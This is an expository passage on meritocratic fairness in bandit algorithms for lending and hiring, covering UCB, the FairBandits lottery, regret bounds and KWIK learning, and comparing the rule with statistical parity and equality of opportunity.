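# Meritocratic fairness in selection algorithms and the assumption that quality is accurately measured

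## Background: choosing among applicants while learning who is qualified

Meritocratic fairness is a rule for algorithms that learn from experience whom to hire, admit or lend to. It requires that a better qualified applicant never have a lower chance of selection than a worse qualified one. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) proposed the rule in *Fairness in Learning*. They built it on two older ideas: the bandit problem, which is a mathematical model of repeated choice, and a proposal from computer science about what it means to treat individuals fairly.

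### The bandit problem

In a simplified example, a lender has money for one loan a day. Each morning several people apply and the lender picks one. By the next morning the lender learns whether that person has repaid or defaulted, but it never learns whether the other applicants would have repaid. Real banks face a similar problem. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank cannot know whether a loan it denied would have been repaid, and that it may have less data about populations that the financial system used to exclude.

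A bandit problem is a repeated choice of this kind among options of unknown value, in which the chooser sees only the outcome of the option it chose. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay out at different rates. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the subject to a 1933 paper and to the design of medical trials, where doctors want to learn which treatment works better while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible.

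Each option is called an arm. In lending, an arm is an applicant or a category of applicants. An applicant's features, which the bandit literature calls the context, are the information in the application, such as income and credit history. After each loan, the lender records the outcome as a number, say 1 for repayment and 0 for default. The literature calls this recorded outcome the "reward". Joseph and colleagues define an applicant's quality as the expected recorded outcome given the applicant's features. When outcomes are recorded as ones and zeros, quality is the probability of repayment.

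The simplest version of the problem does not use applicants' features. Joseph and colleagues describe a loan officer who has already sorted applicants into categories whose members look alike on paper, so each category has one fixed but unknown repayment rate. In the fuller version, the lender has to learn a function that maps features to expected outcomes, and the function may differ between populations. Their example is a college that might give test scores less weight for applicants from a wealthy population that hires tutors than for those from a working-class population that does not.

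How well is the lender doing? The usual yardstick is regret: the total expected outcome that the lender loses by having to learn, compared with always choosing the best applicant. Write μ* for the quality of the best arm and μ(t) for the quality of the arm chosen on day t. After T days the regret is

μ*·T − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T)].

When applicants have their own features, the best available quality changes from day to day, so regret is measured against each day's best applicant. It is calculated from expected outcomes, so a default by a good applicant does not increase it.

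### Exploring and exploiting

The natural policy of lending each day to the kind of applicant with the best record so far can permanently shut out the applicants most likely to repay. Suppose there are two categories, salaried and self-employed, with one applicant from each every day. Salaried applicants repay 80 percent of the time and self-employed applicants 95 percent, but the lender knows neither figure. It tries one loan of each kind. The salaried borrower repays and the self-employed one, by bad luck, defaults, so the averages are 1 and 0. The salaried average can never fall to 0, so the lender never makes another loan to a self-employed applicant. After 10,000 days it has lost about 1,500 expected repayments. It also has no way of noticing the mistake, because it gets no more data on self-employed applicants.

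A selector who is still learning which applicants are qualified must balance exploiting, or choosing whoever looks best on present evidence, against exploring, or choosing someone else in order to learn about them. In hiring, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the choice between recruiting from a population the employer already knows and recruiting from more diverse backgrounds to gather data. Some of the people chosen through exploration will turn out badly, but failing to explore can also do harm, and may harm some groups more than others. In the model of *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025), a lender that approves only applicants above its current credit-score threshold can end up with a threshold that is too high, and so select too few people from minority groups.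 The paper proposes lending to a few applicants below the threshold, down to a floor that limits the risk.

The crudest way to explore is to try every arm a set number of times and then stay with the one that did best. Slivkins calls it a big flaw that the amount of exploration does not depend on what the lender has seen. If one category defaults on nearly every loan, there is little point in finishing its set number of trials.

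### The UCB algorithm

Better algorithms track how much the lender knows about each arm using a confidence interval, a range that contains the unknown quality with a stated high probability. The interval around a category's average is wide after a few loans and narrows as the lender makes more.

The standard algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), picks the arm whose interval reaches highest. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the version that most later work starts from. It tries each arm once, and from then on computes for every arm

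average recorded outcome + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of choices made so far and n is the number of times this arm was the choice. The arm with the largest sum wins. The square root is half the width of the confidence interval. It shrinks as n grows, and for an arm left alone it creeps upward, because t keeps rising while n stands still. No arm is therefore ever out of the running for good. The interval is also a very cautious one: for a given number of loans, the chance that the average overshoots the true quality by more than the square root is at most 1/t⁴, and the same goes for undershooting.

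Slivkins notes that an arm can have a high upper bound either because its average is high or because the lender has little experience of it. Both are good reasons to choose the arm if the aim is to do well over many rounds. Treating every arm as if it were as good as the evidence still allows is called optimism under uncertainty.

In a reversed version of the earlier example, salaried applicants are the better risk. They repay 80 percent of the time, and self-employed applicants repay 75 percent of the time. The lender has records of 10,000 past loans, 9,000 to salaried borrowers and 1,000 to self-employed ones, and the average repayment rates in those records happen to match the true rates exactly. Today the lender switches to UCB, and one applicant of each kind applies.

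| | Salaried applicant | Self-employed applicant |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Past loans to the category | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Average recorded outcome | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Half-width of the interval | 0.045 | 0.136 |
| Confidence interval | 0.755 to 0.845 | 0.614 to 0.886 |

UCB gives the loan to the self-employed applicant because 0.886 is greater than 0.845. The salaried applicant is the better risk and has the better record, but loses because the lender knows less about the self-employed applicant. This choice is reasonable for the lender. Based on the evidence in its loan book, self-employed applicants could still be the better risk by a good margin, and the lender can only find out by lending to them.

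The same thing happens on the following days. If self-employed borrowers go on repaying at 75 percent, their upper bound takes about 1,040 further loans to fall below that of salaried borrowers. The lender's regret over that period is modest, at 0.05 a day or about 52 repayments in all. But each day a salaried applicant is refused in favor of someone less likely to repay, and regret leaves this out because it adds up only the lender's losses. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up to the first paper, calls such people "mistreated". It observes that even when the share of rounds with a wrong choice shrinks toward zero, as it does for any algorithm that learns well, the total number of mistreated people can be large.

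The approach is similar when applicants are described by features, except that each applicant has their own interval. The interval is narrow for someone whose application resembles thousands of earlier ones and wide for someone with an unusual combination of income and history.

People disagree about whether this kind of exploration wrongs the applicant who is passed over. Lee and colleagues warn that an exploring lender may refuse someone its own model predicts will repay, or treat two applicants with similar features differently, and that either could bring legal liability. They also argue that a member of a minority group should not be disadvantaged by a model's uncertainty when that uncertainty comes from a history of exclusion, and they study policies that raise the chance of a loan where uncertainty is high. Such a policy would help the self-employed applicant in the example above,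 but it would disadvantage the salaried applicant because the model is more certain about them, which is not their fault.

### Fairness between groups and fairness between persons

The claim that the salaried applicant was unfairly refused rests on a comparison between two people, but much of the research on fairness in machine learning compares groups. The best-known group standard, statistical parity, requires that every group receive a given decision at the same rate. If 30 percent of all applicants get loans, then 30 percent of the applicants in each group must get them. Other group standards compare rates among people with the same true outcome, such as the approval rate in each group among applicants who would repay.

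Group standards constrain how many members of a group are chosen, but not which ones. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) shows how a group can be harmed even when parity is met. A lender hostile to some group could approve 30 percent of its members, as parity requires, but deliberately pick those least likely to repay, then use their defaults to justify refusing the group later. Carelessness can have a similar effect. An employer may make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take little care over which ones, so that those who could have competed best are never interviewed. Joseph and colleagues add that parity can conflict with accurate selection when populations really differ in the relevant respect.

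Dwork and colleagues proposed an individual standard: people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar treatment. *The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey, links the idea to Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency, as *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) puts it. The exact form needs two ingredients. The first is a measure of similarity, a function d that assigns to every pair of applicants x and y a distance between 0 (alike for this purpose) and 1 (entirely unlike). The other is a selector that may use chance, so that each applicant faces a probability of approval. The condition is then that the treatment of x and the treatment of y differ by no more than d(x, y). For a yes-or-no loan decision this comes to

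|chance of approval for x − chance of approval for y| ≤ d(x, y).

If two applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70 percent chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60 and 80 percent. Two applicants at distance 0 must have the same chance. Within these limits the lender can pursue its own interests, and Dwork and colleagues show that a computer can find the lender's best policy efficiently. The policy assigns chances because a sharp cut-off would break the limits. Two people just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, but one would certainly get the loan and the other would certainly not.

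The framework then depends on d, which someone has to supply. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the availability of the measure "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. They expected the measure to come from outside the firm, perhaps from a regulator or a civil rights organization, and to be public and open to revision. Ideally it would capture the truth about who is similar to whom, but they thought that in practice it would be society's best current approximation.

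The difficulty arises in ordinary cases. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes a company with two vacancies and three eligible applicants. The first has a bachelor's degree and a year of related work, and the second has a master's degree and a year of related work. Before the company can check whether it is being fair, it needs a number for how similar each pair of applicants is. It would have to decide, for example, whether the first applicant is closer to the second than to the third, and by how much. It is hard to say where these numbers would come from.

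Dwork and colleagues pointed to measures already in use, such as credit scores for loans and combinations of grades and test scores for college admission. They remarked in a footnote that a credit score, being a single number, looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity.

In their 2016 proposal, Joseph and colleagues drop the externally supplied distance and compare applicants by quality, defined as their expected recorded outcome. A bandit problem already contains this quantity, so no regulator has to decide how far a bachelor's degree is from a master's. Two applicants with the same probability of repayment must have the same chance of the loan. If the probabilities differ, the applicant who is less likely to repay must not have the higher chance.

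With Dwork and colleagues' measure, the designer of the algorithm knows the distances from the start, and fairness restricts the firm only where it conflicts with what the firm wants. By contrast, a lender that knew every applicant's probability of repayment would satisfy Joseph and colleagues' rule just by following its own interest, since it would always lend to the best applicant and could break ties by lot. The rule conflicts with the lender's interest only while the lender is still learning these probabilities. Joseph and colleagues therefore require that, with high probability, the rule hold in every round from the first loan onward, including the thousand or so days on which UCB would turn the salaried applicant away to learn about the other one.

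## The rule: a better applicant never has a lower chance

In the 2016 version of the lending problem, one applicant from each of k populations arrives every round and the lender funds exactly one of them. Write x_j for the features of the applicant from population j, and f_j for the unknown function that links features to expected outcomes in that population. The applicant's quality is then f_j(x_j). The history is everything the lender has on file when the round begins: earlier applications, its own choices, and the outcomes of the loans it made. Given that history, the algorithm assigns each applicant a chance of selection, π_j. Joseph and colleagues call the algorithm δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the history, in every round and for every pair of applicants j and j′,

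π_j > π_j′ only if f_j(x_j) > f_j′(x_j′).

This rule forbids favoring the worse applicant and requires equal chances for equally good applicants. If two applicants have qualities of 0.7 and 0.8, the weaker one cannot have the higher chance. If both have a quality of 0.8, neither is better, so neither can have the higher chance and their chances must be equal.

The guarantee must hold whichever applicants turn up and whatever the true functions are. An algorithm that always picks the applicant from population 1 satisfies the inequality if those applicants are always the best, but it isn't δ-fair, because it violates the inequality when they aren't. The designer chooses δ. At δ = 0.01, the chance that the algorithm makes even one unfair choice during the whole run is at most 1%.

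Joseph and colleagues also consider a weaker rule, which requires only that equally good applicants have equal chances. This is a special case of Dwork and colleagues' principle that similar people should be treated similarly. But it would let a lender give every loan to the applicant least likely to repay, as long as no two applicants were exactly tied. Joseph and colleagues prefer the full rule as an account of fair treatment, though they note that all their results also hold for the weaker one.

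### The 2017 version

In the 2017 text of their follow-up paper, Joseph and colleagues leave populations out of the definition. Quality is now a weighted sum of an applicant's features, with a single list of unknown weights β for everyone:

⟨β, x⟩ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d.

An algorithm is "weakly meritocratic" if, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every two applicants x and x′,

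if ⟨β, x⟩ ≥ ⟨β, x′⟩, then π(x) ≥ π(x′).

The 2017 condition is equivalent to the 2016 condition. Suppose x′ has a higher chance than x. Under the 2017 condition, x cannot be at least as good as x′, so x′ must be strictly better, as the 2016 condition requires. If the two are equally good, the 2017 condition applies in both directions, so their chances must be equal. The two versions are so close that Gohar and colleagues print the 2016 formula under the 2017 name.

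The bigger change is that any number of people from any population may now apply, and the lender may fund one of them, a fixed number, or as many as it likes. The symbol π(x) stands for the chance that the lender picks x. A lender that can fund any number can obey the rule without randomness by accepting everyone above a certain quality and refusing everyone below it. If it has only one loan and two applicants tie for best, it must choose between them by lottery.

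The college in the earlier example can use a single list of weights and still give test scores less weight for applicants who had tutors, if the list is made longer. With two populations and two features, say test scores and grades, the college can describe each applicant by four numbers. Applicants from the first population have their scores and grades in the first two places and zeros in the last two, and applicants from the second population have zeros in the first two places and their scores and grades in the last two. The four weights in β then contain a separate pair for each population. The college needs to know which population each applicant belongs to, but the definition of fairness doesn't refer to groups.

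### What passes and what fails

A lender that draws lots among all its applicants always obeys the rule, because every applicant has the same chance. But the lender never gets better at lending. If half its applicants repay 80 percent of the time and half repay 40 percent, it will collect on about 60 percent of its loans in the tenth year, just as in the first.

Always funding the best applicant and breaking ties by lot also satisfies the rule. If three applicants have qualities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their chances are 100, 0 and 0 percent. The second-best applicant has the same chance as the worst. The rule allows this because it only forbids giving a better applicant a lower chance than a worse one.

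The rule covers every pair of applicants, so chances of 60, 10 and 30 percent for the same three people would break it. The best applicant has the highest chance, but the 0.8 applicant has a lower chance than the 0.7 applicant. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, apply the rule to platforms that learn, for example, which creator's video to show a viewer. They point out that evidence that an option is not the best does not show how it ranks against the remaining ones. A fair algorithm therefore has to be more careful about dropping options than one that only has to find the best.

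Suppose that two applicants from different groups both have a quality of 0.8, and the lender always breaks the tie in favor of group A. This violates the rule, but the lender's regret stays at zero, so a lender that monitors only its losses will never notice. Breaking the tie in favor of a disadvantaged group also violates the rule, although the law in some countries allows it.

But if one applicant's quality is 0.801 and the other's is 0.800, the lender may give them chances of 100 percent and 0 percent. It is odd that one extra repayment per thousand loans can decide who gets the loan, when an exact tie requires equal chances. Under the condition of Dwork and colleagues, the two chances could differ by at most a tenth of a percentage point if distance is the difference in quality. *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* (2017) includes a similar requirement, that similar arms have similar chances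 of being chosen.

Other work has loosened the rule near ties. Gohar and colleagues describe two relaxations that Jabbari and others proposed in 2017 for problems where each decision changes the later options and the exact rule is exponentially hard to satisfy. The first forbids only very different chances for equally good options. The second forbids only favoring a substantially worse option over a better one, so a lender with a tolerance of 0.01 could prefer the 0.800 applicant to the 0.801 applicant.

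The rule also does not promise each group an equal share of the loans. Joseph and colleagues say in a footnote to the 2016 paper that if one population is less creditworthy on average, an algorithm that gives its members fewer loans is not necessarily discriminatory. But if an applicant from that population is at least as creditworthy as another applicant on a given day, the lender cannot favor the other applicant, whatever the groups' averages are.

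### A minimal demand that holds in every round

The 2017 name includes the word "weakly" because an algorithm must not favor a worse applicant but need not favor a better one. Joseph and colleagues therefore present the rule as necessary but not sufficient for fairness, and they add that it is not guaranteed to correct past inequities. It would be strange to call a permanent lottery meritocratic in the ordinary sense, and they don't claim that it is.

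A minimal condition is useful for proving how much fairness slows learning. If this condition slows learning, any stricter condition that includes it must slow learning at least as much. But an algorithm that satisfies the minimal condition may still fail a stricter one.

The condition is minimal, but it allows no exceptions during learning. In *Better Fair Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, a short version of the follow-up paper, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues stress that learning may take a long time or never end. They see no clear way to tolerate even a small fraction of unfair rounds without allowing discrimination against an equally small population. Suppose a lender may be unfair in 1 percent of 10,000 rounds, and members of a small minority apply in only 100 of the 10,000. The lender could then treat every one of them unfairly and stay within its allowance.

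In a simulation in the follow-up paper, a version of UCB screened ten applicants per round, each with two features, and accepted everyone whose upper confidence bound was above zero. (Outcomes in this model can be negative.) Over 10,000 rounds, it turned away nearly 400 people while accepting someone less qualified, averaged over 100 runs. That is about 0.4 percent of the 100,000 applicants, which many lenders would probably consider tolerable.

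UCB can also mistreat one group more often than another. In a second simulation, 80 to 95 percent of applicants came from a population whose two features were always identical, and the rest came from a population whose features were independent. Only the first feature affected the outcome. Over the first 25 rounds, members of the majority were significantly more likely to be mistreated, because UCB favors applicants whose expected outcomes are uncertain, and those applicants were more often in the minority. Unfairness to a majority can still be a concern because, as the authors point out, the group with a history of discrimination can be the majority in the data, for example in criminal sentencing.

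Zhang and Wang go further and require the rule to hold in every round for every possible context, whether or not it arises. In their setting, a context is a viewer's profile and the options are creators. A platform that ranked creators correctly for common kinds of viewer but wrongly for a rare kind would break their version of the rule even in rounds when no viewer of the rare kind arrived.

### Applying the rule only between groups, or in one direction

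Each round of the 2016 model contains one applicant per population, so the rule applies only to people from different populations. The 2017 definition applies to every pair of applicants. Joseph and colleagues describe this as the most stringent choice and mention two ways to relax it.

The rule can be restricted to pairs of applicants from different groups. Suppose group A has two applicants with qualities of 0.8 and 0.7, and group B has one with 0.6. Neither applicant from A can have a lower chance than the applicant from B, but the selector can still prefer the 0.7 applicant from A to the 0.8 one. The restricted rule would therefore allow an employer to hire the owner's nephew over a better candidate from the same group.

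The rule can also protect only one group, such as B. An applicant from B must then never have a lower chance than a less qualified applicant from A, but an applicant from A may have a lower chance than a less qualified applicant from B. The selector could choose the 0.6 applicant in the example, and could also break ties in favor of B. This variant allows preferences that help a disadvantaged group but forbids preferences that harm it.

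### Other standards applied to the same applicants

To compare the rule with other standards of fairness, suppose that the lender already knows every applicant's quality, so it has nothing to learn. It has 60 loans for 200 applicants. Group A has 100 applicants, 60 with a quality of 0.8 and 40 with a quality of 0.4. Group B also has 100 applicants, but only 20 have a quality of 0.8 and the other 80 have a quality of 0.4.

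The table shows each kind of applicant's chance of a loan under five policies. The rows for statistical parity and equality of opportunity each show the policy with the highest expected number of repayments among those that meet the standard.

| Policy | A, quality 0.8 | A, quality 0.4 | B, quality 0.8 | B, quality 0.4 | Expected repayments | Obeys the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among the 0.8 applicants | 75% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 48.0 | Yes |
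| Statistical parity | 50% | 0% | 100% | 12.5% | 44.0 | No |
| Equality of opportunity | 53.3% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 44.8 | No |
| In proportion to quality | 42.9% | 21.4% | 42.9% | 21.4% | 37.7 | Yes |
| Lottery among everyone | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 33.6 | Yes |

The lottery among the 0.8 applicants satisfies the rule and earns the lender as much as any policy can. On average, it gives group A 45 loans and group B 15.

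**Statistical parity** requires 30 loans for each group. The lender's best way to meet this requirement is to fund half of A's strong applicants, all of B's strong applicants, and ten of B's weaker ones. A strong applicant from A is then half as likely to get a loan as an equally strong applicant from B, so the policy breaks the rule.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that parity can rule out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who will repay. They propose **equality of opportunity** instead, which requires people who would repay to have the same chance of approval in each group:

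P(approved | group A, would repay) = P(approved | group B, would repay).

A stricter standard in the same paper, equalized odds, requires equal approval rates among those who would default as well.

In the example, an average of 64 applicants from A and 48 from B would repay. The lottery among the 0.8 applicants gives loans to 36 of the 64, or 56 percent, but only 12 of the 48, or 25 percent. To equalize these percentages, Hardt and colleagues set a separate cut-off score for each group, with a lottery at the cut-off if necessary. Here, both percentages become 40. But a 0.8 applicant from A now has a 53 percent chance of a loan, while a 0.8 applicant from B is certain to get one, and the rule forbids this difference.

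Could the lender obey the rule and meet one of these group standards at the same time? Under the rule, everyone with a quality of 0.8 has the same chance p, and everyone with a quality of 0.4 has the same chance q. Statistical parity then requires

0.6p + 0.4q = 0.2p + 0.8q,

which is true only if p = q. Equality of opportunity also has p = q as its only solution, since three quarters of A's would-be repayers are strong applicants but only a third of B's are. With these applicants, the only policy that obeys the rule and either group standard is the lottery among everyone, which ignores quality altogether.

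The conflict arises because the groups have different mixes of qualities. If the mixes were the same, giving applicants of equal quality equal chances would produce both statistical parity and equality of opportunity. The rule would also produce equality of opportunity if the features showed for certain who would repay, because everyone who would repay would then have a quality of 1 and therefore the same chance.

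I think the two standards differ most on this last point, because it concerns who should bear the burden of uncertainty. Of the 48 people in B who would repay, 32 have an estimated 40 percent chance of repaying, compared with 16 of the 64 in A. Under the rule, these people have a quality of 0.4 and no claim to a better chance than anyone else with that number. Hardt and colleagues want to shift the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the lender. In the example, the lender loses about three expected repayments, which gives it a reason to collect better information.

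*Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018) notes that group standards constrain only averages over people. Strong applicants in A therefore have no complaint under either standard, although they do under the rule. But both group policies in the table satisfy the one-directional variant of the rule, which protects only B, because neither policy gives an applicant from B a lower chance than an equally or less qualified applicant from A.

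**Selection in proportion to merit** addresses a different objection to the rule, that it allows the best option to be chosen every time. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, give the example of a website that learns which new album to promote on its front page. A standard bandit algorithm will soon show only the album with the highest click rate, even if others are almost as good, and this may drive deserving artists out of business. The rule of Joseph and colleagues does not prevent this, because the best policy under it still shows only that album.

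Wang and colleagues instead choose a merit function f, which turns an option's expected outcome μ into a positive number and increases with it. Each option's chance must be proportional to its merit:

π(a) = f(μ_a) / [f(μ_1) + f(μ_2) + … + f(μ_K)],

where K is the number of options. For any given f, only one policy satisfies this. If merit is simply quality, and the formula is scaled up from one choice to 60 loans, each 0.8 applicant in the example has a 43 percent chance and each 0.4 applicant has a 21 percent chance. If merit is the square of quality, the chances are 55 and 14 percent. The steeper the function, the closer the policy comes to always choosing the best.

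Selection in proportion to merit always obeys the rule when qualities are known, because better applicants have higher chances and equals have equal ones. But the rule does not require proportionality, since both lotteries in the table obey it without being proportional. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) uses "meritocratic fairness" to mean selection in proportion to merit, not this rule. By that standard, choosing the best options more often than in proportion to their merit is unfair.

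The two approaches also differ while the lender is still learning. Wang and colleagues measure how far the algorithm's chances are from the proportional ones in each round, and call the total over all rounds "fairness regret". Their version of UCB keeps this total to roughly the square root of the product of K and the number of rounds, provided that merit never comes too close to zero and the merit function is not too steep. The average unfairness per round therefore shrinks toward zero, but the algorithm may still be unfair in any particular round. For example, it may give a worse option the higher chance because less is known about it.

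## How an algorithm can obey the rule while learning, and what it costs

UCB explores by favoring the applicants it has the least data on. A lender that obeys the rule from the first loan onward cannot do this, so it has to explore by lottery. FairBandits, an algorithm that Joseph and colleagues published in 2016, does so for the simple version of the problem, in which applicants fall into k categories with fixed repayment rates. It gives two applicants different chances of a loan only when there is strong evidence about which is better.

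### FairBandits

FairBandits keeps a list of active arms. At the start every arm is on the list, with an estimated quality of 1/2 and a confidence interval from 0 to 1. In each round the algorithm

1. finds the active arm whose interval reaches highest,
2. keeps every active arm chained to it and drops the others for good,
3. picks one of the remaining arms at random, with equal chances,
4. records the outcome and updates the average and the interval of the arm it picked.

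Two arms are linked if their intervals overlap, and chained if a series of links connects them. Suppose that four applicants have these intervals:

| Applicant | Confidence interval | Overlaps with | Chance of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 to 0.90 | B | 1/3 |
| B | 0.55 to 0.75 | A and C | 1/3 |
| C | 0.40 to 0.60 | B | 1/3 |
| D | 0.10 to 0.30 | nobody | 0 |

The lender must give A and C equal chances, even though A's interval lies wholly above C's and the lender can already be confident that A is better. A and B could both have a quality of 0.72, and the rule would then require equal chances for them. B and C could both have a quality of 0.57, so they need equal chances too. This links A's chance to C's through B's. The lender can drop D because the top of D's interval is below the bottom of C's.

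If the qualities of A, B and C are at the midpoints of their intervals, the lottery's expected outcome is 0.65, which is 0.15 less than the lender would get from A. The chain breaks up as data come in. Once the intervals of B and C no longer overlap, C leaves the lottery, and A and B each have a one-half chance of being chosen.

After n observations of an arm, in round t, the half-width of its interval is about

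√( ln(π²t² / 3δ) / 2n ),

where π is the number 3.14159… and not a chance of selection. With this width, the chance that the interval misses the arm's quality in round t is at most 6δ/(π²t²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the chances of a miss over all rounds add up to at most δ, however long the lender continues. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval therefore contains the quality it is meant to contain, in every round.

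The fairness of the algorithm follows in a few lines. Suppose that all the intervals are correct and that applicant i is at least as good as applicant j. Active arms all have the same chance, so the algorithm could break the rule only by dropping i while keeping j. Write u for the top of an interval, ℓ for the bottom, and μ for quality. Then

u_i ≥ μ_i ≥ μ_j ≥ ℓ_j,

so i's interval reaches at least as high as the bottom of j's. The chain that contains j covers everything from ℓ_j up to the highest upper bound without a gap, so i's interval must overlap with some part of it. That makes i part of the chain, and the algorithm would not have dropped it.

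### What the lottery costs

In the earlier example, salaried applicants repay 80 percent of the time and self-employed applicants 75 percent. A lender that uses FairBandits chooses between them by coin toss every day until the two intervals separate. If the lender starts with no data, sets δ at 0.01, and sees averages that match the actual rates, the intervals take about 43,400 days to separate. The table compares FairBandits with UCB over the same period, under the same assumption about the averages.

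| Over 43,400 days | UCB | FairBandits |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the self-employed applicant gets the loan | about 4,000 | about 21,700 |
| Salaried applicant's chance on those days | 0% | 50% |
| Expected repayments lost | about 200 | about 1,090 |

FairBandits costs the lender about five times as much as UCB and turns away the better applicant about five times as often. Averaged over all days, a salaried applicant has a 91 percent chance of a loan from the UCB lender and a 50 percent chance from the fair one. The rule guarantees that their chance on any given day is at least as high as that of someone less likely to repay. When there is only one loan a day, this guarantee leaves both salaried applicants and the lender worse off.

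Joseph and colleagues prove that, if δ is below 1/√T, the regret of FairBandits over T rounds is at most of order

√( k³ T ln(Tk/δ) ),

where "of order" means up to a constant factor. The reasoning has three steps:

- After t rounds of lotteries, the algorithm has picked each active arm about t/k times, so each interval has a width of about √(k ln(t/δ)/t).
- A chain can string up to k intervals together, so the worst active arm may be k widths below the best one. The loss in round t is therefore at most about √(k³ ln(t/δ)/t).
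- Adding up these losses over T rounds gives the bound.

A lender whose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 can lose at most 1 per round, so the bound is informative only when the number of rounds, T, is well above k³. For UCB, the corresponding number is of order k. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 10 categories this bound needs 1,000 rounds and UCB's needs 10. With 100 categories, the numbers are a million and 100.

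Without assumptions about how far apart the arms' expected rewards are, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order √(kT), so worst-case regret would grow with the square root of T even without the fairness rule. Fairness multiplies √(kT) by k and by a logarithmic factor.

### Why no fair algorithm can do better

Joseph and colleagues also show that the k³ is unavoidable. They construct a set of arms that look like the rungs of a ladder. A coin toss decides whether the quality of arm i is

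1/3 + i/(3k) or 1/3 + (i+1)/(3k).

With ten arms, the first has a quality of 0.367 or 0.400, the second 0.400 or 0.433, and so on up to the tenth, at 0.667 or 0.700. Each arm shares one possible value with the next, so two neighbors are tied with probability 1/4.

A fair algorithm may break the rule with probability at most δ whatever the arms' qualities are, so the same limit applies when coin tosses set those qualities. The algorithm would exceed this limit if it treated two neighboring arms differently while the data still left a serious possibility that they were tied. It must therefore give every pair of neighbors equal chances, which means giving all ten arms equal chances, until it can tell apart the two possible values of at least one arm.

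With ten arms, these values differ by 0.033. The average of n ones and zeros typically misses the underlying rate by about 0.5/√n, so each arm needs around 900 loans before the typical error falls to half that difference. A lottery among ten arms picks each one about once every ten rounds, so this takes about 9,000 rounds. In general, with k arms, the algorithm needs on the order of k² observations per arm, and therefore k³ rounds. During this time its average outcome is about 0.53, while the best arm would give 0.67 or 0.70.

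The *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this lower bound matches the upper bound for FairBandits when T is about k³. The argument uses only ties, so it also holds for the weaker rule about equals.

UCB does well on the same ladder because it doesn't need to sort the lower arms. It can neglect the first and second arms as soon as both look clearly worse than the tenth, without learning which of the two is better. A fair algorithm can do this only if no chain of possible ties connects the bottom of the ladder to the top.

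### Learners that know what they know

When applicants have features, different people apply every day and the lender cannot permanently drop anyone. It has to learn the function that links features to quality. In the 2016 paper, Joseph and colleagues show that learning this function fairly is closely related to an older problem called "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning.

A KWIK learner receives the features of one applicant at a time and returns either a prediction of the applicant's quality or "I don't know". It receives a recorded outcome only after returning "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the applicant's quality. The learner's KWIK bound, m(ε, δ), is the largest number of times it can return "I don't know".

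Joseph and colleagues turn any KWIK learner into a fair algorithm. The lender runs one copy of the learner for each population. If every copy makes a prediction for today's applicants, the lender puts an interval of ε on either side of each prediction and holds a lottery among the applicants whose intervals connect to the top one, directly or through a chain of overlaps. If any copy returns "I don't know", the lender holds a lottery among all of today's applicants. A copy that had no prediction learns from the outcome only if the lottery selects its applicant. Otherwise the lender resets that copy to its state before the round.

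In rounds with predictions, a chain of k intervals can put the chosen applicant up to 2kε below the best. In the other rounds, which are decided by lottery, the loss can be as high as 1. Each copy gets an outcome from about one in every k lotteries, so a copy that needs m outcomes can cause about km lotteries, and all k copies together can cause about k²m. A smaller ε reduces the loss in rounds with predictions but raises m, so the algorithm picks the ε that balances the two losses.

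**From fairness to KWIK.** The reverse conversion is more surprising, because a fair algorithm returns only chances of selection, not estimates of quality. To estimate one applicant's quality, Joseph and colleagues set up imaginary contests between the applicant and dummies with known qualities of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and look at the chances the fair algorithm would assign in each. Suppose the applicant has the higher chance against every dummy up to 0.6, an equal chance against the dummy at 0.7, and the lower chance against every dummy from 0.8 upward. Since the algorithm favors only better applicants, the applicant's quality must be between 0.6 and 0.8.

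If the chances are equal against two or more dummies, the learner returns "I don't know". In at least one of these contests the two sides differ in quality, so giving them equal chances adds to the fair algorithm's regret. A fair algorithm with low regret can therefore produce only a limited number of these answers.

A lender that learns fairly must therefore end up with reliable estimates for nearly every applicant, while an unfair one only needs to find good applicants often enough. How much extra learning this requires depends on the kind of function the lender has to learn.

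**Linear functions.** If quality is a weighted sum of d features, a known KWIK learner has a bound of order d³/ε⁴, leaving out logarithms. The conversion then gives a fair algorithm with regret of order

T^(4/5) k^(6/5) d^(3/5),

or k³ ln(k/δ) if that is larger. This is polynomial, which means that the cost grows as some fixed power of the number of features and populations. But the powers are high. The bound becomes informative only after about d³k⁶ rounds, or eight million for two features and ten populations.

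**Conjunctions.** Now suppose an applicant repays if and only if he or she has every feature on an unknown list. In Joseph and colleagues' example, the list is a college degree, a clean driving history and no past defaults.

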